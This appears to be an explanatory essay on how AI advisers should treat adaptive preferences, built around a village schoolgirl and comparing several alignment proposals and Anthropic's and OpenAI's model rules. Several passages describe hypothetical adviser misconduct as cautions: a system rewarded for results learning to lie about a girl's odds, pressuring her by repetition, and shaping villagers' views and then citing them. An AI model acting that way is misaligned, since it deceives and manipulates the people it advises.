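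This adviser would tell the schoolgirl her true odds, whether or not her parents liked it. It would also refuse to help anyone falsify her age for a wedding. And it couldn't lie to her, even for her own good. A system rewarded only for results might learn to exaggerate girls' chances because they work harder when it does. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit, not as one good to be weighed against others, so no improvement in exam results could justify the lie.

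The floor is less useful for questions about where a preference came from. When people disagree about which result counts as success, Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal decide. If the girl's goal is to marry, a competent adviser helps her marry. Accurate odds might change the girl's mind, but her friend already has accurate odds, and the floor gives the adviser no reason to ask how the friend came by her goal.

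Kazeev and Phan also seem inconsistent about gender roles. They consider a disagreement legitimate if no external benchmark shows one side to be right and both sides meet a minimum standard of conduct, such as not lying or breaking the law. They treat individualism and collectivism this way, and call it incompetent to give a collectivist user career advice that assumes individualism. Yet they list gender roles among the values they want to exclude, while conceding that no external benchmark applies to them. By their own test, the view that women should put family before office seems legitimate as long as nobody lies or breaks the law for it. To exclude it, they would need a further standard, such as equality, and would have to defend that standard openly.

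Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, offers a further standard, which values a system by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Some harms would be too serious for gains elsewhere to make up for. A school using this standard would look at what its former pupils were able to do ten years later, including whether they were healthy, could earn a living and had a say in their own households. This standard has an advantage over scoring the adviser by satisfaction, because the adviser would gain nothing by persuading girls to want less.

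Ruan proposes the theory for economies in which machines do much of the thinking, and deliberately gives no formula. People would first have to decide, by some legitimate procedure, which capabilities count, whose they are and how to divide them. The school would also have to explain, as with Nussbaum's list, why its standard should outweigh the friend's informed preference.

### Widening her options and leaving the choice to her

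An adviser could do less than any of this. It could tell the schoolgirl the odds, put her in touch with a woman who runs a district office, arrange for her to spend a month in the capital, keep her school place open, and then help her with whatever she chose.

*Constructive Alignment* gives a formal reason for this approach. The less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour keeping her options open. One measure of those options, called empowerment, is how much a person's actions determine which future she ends up in. If every course of action leads to the same marriage, her empowerment is zero. If she can reliably bring about any one of $n$ different futures, it is

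$$\log_2 n,$$

so two futures give her 1 bit of empowerment and four give her 2.

A major advantage of this approach is that the adviser doesn't need to know why the girl wants to marry. A girl who has misjudged her chances gets better information, and one whose preference has adapted to her circumstances sees a life she had never considered. A girl who wanted to marry all along loses a month. Some evidence suggests the approach can work. Girls in West Bengal raised their aspirations when women led their villages, and *Constructive Alignment* cites earlier research by its authors in which correcting students' false beliefs about education changed what they wanted from it.

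This isn't neutral, though, because the adviser can't describe every possible future, and the ones it leaves out are harder to want. If it tells a girl about government posts but not nursing, shopkeeping or the village's own weaving business, it has already steered her. It also has to decide when to stop. If she has visited the capital and still says no, she has answered the question, and raising it again every week would be an attempt to wear her down.

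New options can also make her worse off. Her uncle might take her out of school early if he hears about the scholarship. Some options close others, since a fiancé may not wait six years. An adviser that only maximised the number of futures open to people would advise her never to marry and would try to persuade a monk to give up his vows. People often value a choice because it is binding, so keeping options open makes more sense as a temporary rule for someone who is still deciding than as a lifelong goal.

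### Limiting how far the system changes her

Even an adviser that only informs a person will change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* accepts this and proposes a way to govern the change. An AI system would try to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits. Her wants, goals and values must not conflict too much with one another. She must endorse the result when she looks back. The system's influence on her must not exceed a set amount. Her factual beliefs must not become less accurate, and her options must stay open while the system is unsure what she wants.

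To measure influence, designers compare her preferences $\theta_t$ at time $t$ under the system's way of acting, $\pi$, with what they would have been under some baseline, $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B.$$

Here $d$ measures distance, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any time, and $B$ is the limit on the total of all the gaps.

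Suppose the schoolgirl's wish to go on studying is 50 on a scale of 100, and would fade by 5 points a term without the adviser. An adviser that keeps it at 50 creates a gap of 5 points in the first term, 10 in the second and 15 in the third. If $\delta_{\max}$, the limit on this gap, is 10, the adviser exceeds it in the third term. But the paper also suggests that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. If a good tutor would have kept her wish at 50, the same adviser has had no influence, and an adviser that did nothing would exceed the limit in the third term.

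So whether encouraging her counts as manipulation depends on the choice of baseline. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's preferences already reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that preserving their agency may then require intervention. It doesn't say who should decide when this applies.

A strict limit on inner conflict also has a drawback, because it could favour adaptation. A girl who wants both to please her family and to study is in conflict, and giving up studying may be the quickest way to end it. Women who start to question their position often become more conflicted before they become less so, so a strict limit could stop the adviser from telling the girl things that would unsettle her. The limit on false beliefs is easier to defend, because it stops the adviser from comforting her with falsehoods while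 still allowing unsettling facts.

### Keeping up as values change

An AI adviser that keeps acting on the values of a single year will eventually be out of date. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that researchers had built AI with their own values in 1956 and that it had become as widely used as chatbots are today. People now would find its values repressive, and it would still be holding them back.

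Retraining a large model whenever values change is expensive, so Freedman proposes a jury of small models, each representing one person's judgements. The jurors rank the answers that a chatbot could give, and a voting rule picks the winner. Juror $n$ scores answer $i$ by

$$R_n(i) = w_n \cdot \phi(i),$$

where $\phi(i)$ records how far the answer supports or opposes certain concerns and $w_n$ records how much the juror cares about each. Freedman tested the idea on simulated jurors from three centuries, using six concerns: care, equality, reward according to merit, loyalty, authority and purity. One question was whether children should obey their parents without question. An answer that demanded obedience even to a harsh father was rated −1 on care, −1 on merit and +2 on authority. The typical sixteenth-century traditionalist has weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 on these, and so scores it

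$$-0.5 - 0.8 + 2.4 = 1.1.$$

A typical progressive of the twenty-first century, with weights of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.4, scores it −2.2.

Adding a juror means estimating only a few weights, so renewing the jury can take little work. Freedman proves that if jurors serve for $\omega$ periods and the population's values move by at most $\delta$ in each, out-of-date jurors add no more than $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. With five-year terms and a drift of at most 0.02 a year, the bound is 0.04. If the villagers changed their minds about girls' schooling after a woman had led the council, the adviser's answers would reflect the change within a few years instead of repeating their parents' views.

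The jury would follow the villagers' views just as closely if those views changed for a bad reason. Freedman's method adapts after values have changed and has no step for checking why they changed. It works the same way forwards or backwards in time, which is why Freedman could test it on past centuries. If a ministry's textbook or the adviser itself persuaded the villagers that girls should stay at home, new jurors would reflect the change and the jury would still match the population. In the worst case, the adviser would shape the villagers' views and then cite them as its authority.

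Whoever sets up the jury also makes choices that can change its answer. Freedman compared four voting rules on three questions. Juries drawn from a single century chose the same answer under all four rules in seven cases out of nine, but mixed juries did so in only one out of three. Freedman invented the jurors' weights, so these figures only illustrate the problem, but they suggest that the voting rule matters most where people disagree most. Freedman acknowledges that choosing the jurors, questions and voting rule means choosing whose values count.

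### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers of commercial chatbots have already had to write rules about autonomy. In the January 2026 version of its rules for Claude, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to lean towards respecting their autonomy when they want help with something legal that endangers only themselves. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing, avoid manipulating them, and accept only the kinds of reliance they would endorse on reflection.

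OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instructs a model not to steer users towards its own agenda, and to raise any concerns it has but leave the decision to the user. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18. These put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and have the model encourage them to seek support offline from people they trust.

Both companies therefore want their models to inform people and defer to them. Anthropic's references to flourishing and reflection give Claude somewhat more room to consider the reasons behind a request, while OpenAI emphasizes not steering people more. OpenAI's principles for teenagers fit the schoolgirl's age and would help her if she had a sympathetic aunt, but they could harm her if the model sent her to her uncle.

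Neither document, in these versions, sets a rule for preferences formed under deprivation. Concern for a person's long-term flourishing could lead a model to ask about such preferences, but asking whether the person endorses them on reflection wouldn't reliably identify them. The deferential wife, for example, might endorse relying on Claude just as she endorses deferring to her husband.

### Entrenching preferences or overriding them

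If an AI adviser never judges where preferences came from, it will help carry out, and so entrench, whatever the village has taught girls to want. But if it does judge, its developer decides which of the girls' preferences count, and so gains power over what they come to want. Asking a larger group to write the rule for which preferences count doesn't solve the problem, because that group's surroundings shaped its views too.

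Human advisers face the same choice, but their mistakes affect fewer people and vary more. One who thinks every clever girl belongs in the capital may advise a few hundred girls, and the adviser at the next school may think the opposite. A single AI model could advise girls in 10,000 villages with the same bias in every one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system tried to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity. They point out that even well-meaning developers need investors and must obey governments, and they would rather have many systems with different standards. That would spread the power, but the schoolgirl would still have only the system her school had bought.

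A rule for discounting preferences could also serve the interests of whoever controls the adviser. A government could tell the adviser that pupils' wish for free elections comes only from foreign propaganda and should therefore count for less. The claim might even be partly true. The adviser could then doubt a girl's wish to vote under the same rule that lets it doubt her wish to obey her husband.

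Russell promised to put nobody's values into the machines, but near the end of *Human Compatible* he considers changing people's preferences on a very large scale. He fears that people who leave everything to machines will lose the ability, and eventually the desire, to run their own lives. He thinks the remedy is mainly cultural, and calls for a movement to reshape people's ideals and preferences towards autonomy and ability and away from dependence. He adds that this might require help from superintelligent machines.

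This needn't contradict his promise. People could decide for themselves that they want to be more independent and ask machines to help, much as someone who wishes he liked exercise might hire a trainer. But some people would be happy to let machines look after them, and the movement would be trying to change what they want. If machines helped persuade them, somebody would have decided that a preference for autonomy deserves more support than a preference for comfort. Most philosophers would probably agree, but this is a judgement about which preferences people ought to have, and Russell's machines couldn't derive it just by observing the preferences people have now.

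Some judgements give a developer less power than others. An adviser that tells the schoolgirl her true odds has to be right about the job market, and she can check its answer with someone else. If it refuses to write her letter, it relies on a view about her life that she may have no way to challenge. Kazeev and Phan suggest that developers publish their rules in numbered versions, with reasons, and let affected communities contest them. Outsiders could then at least see when a company had changed its mind about what people should want. The schoolgirl could use this process only if the rules were in her language and she could object without going through her uncle.
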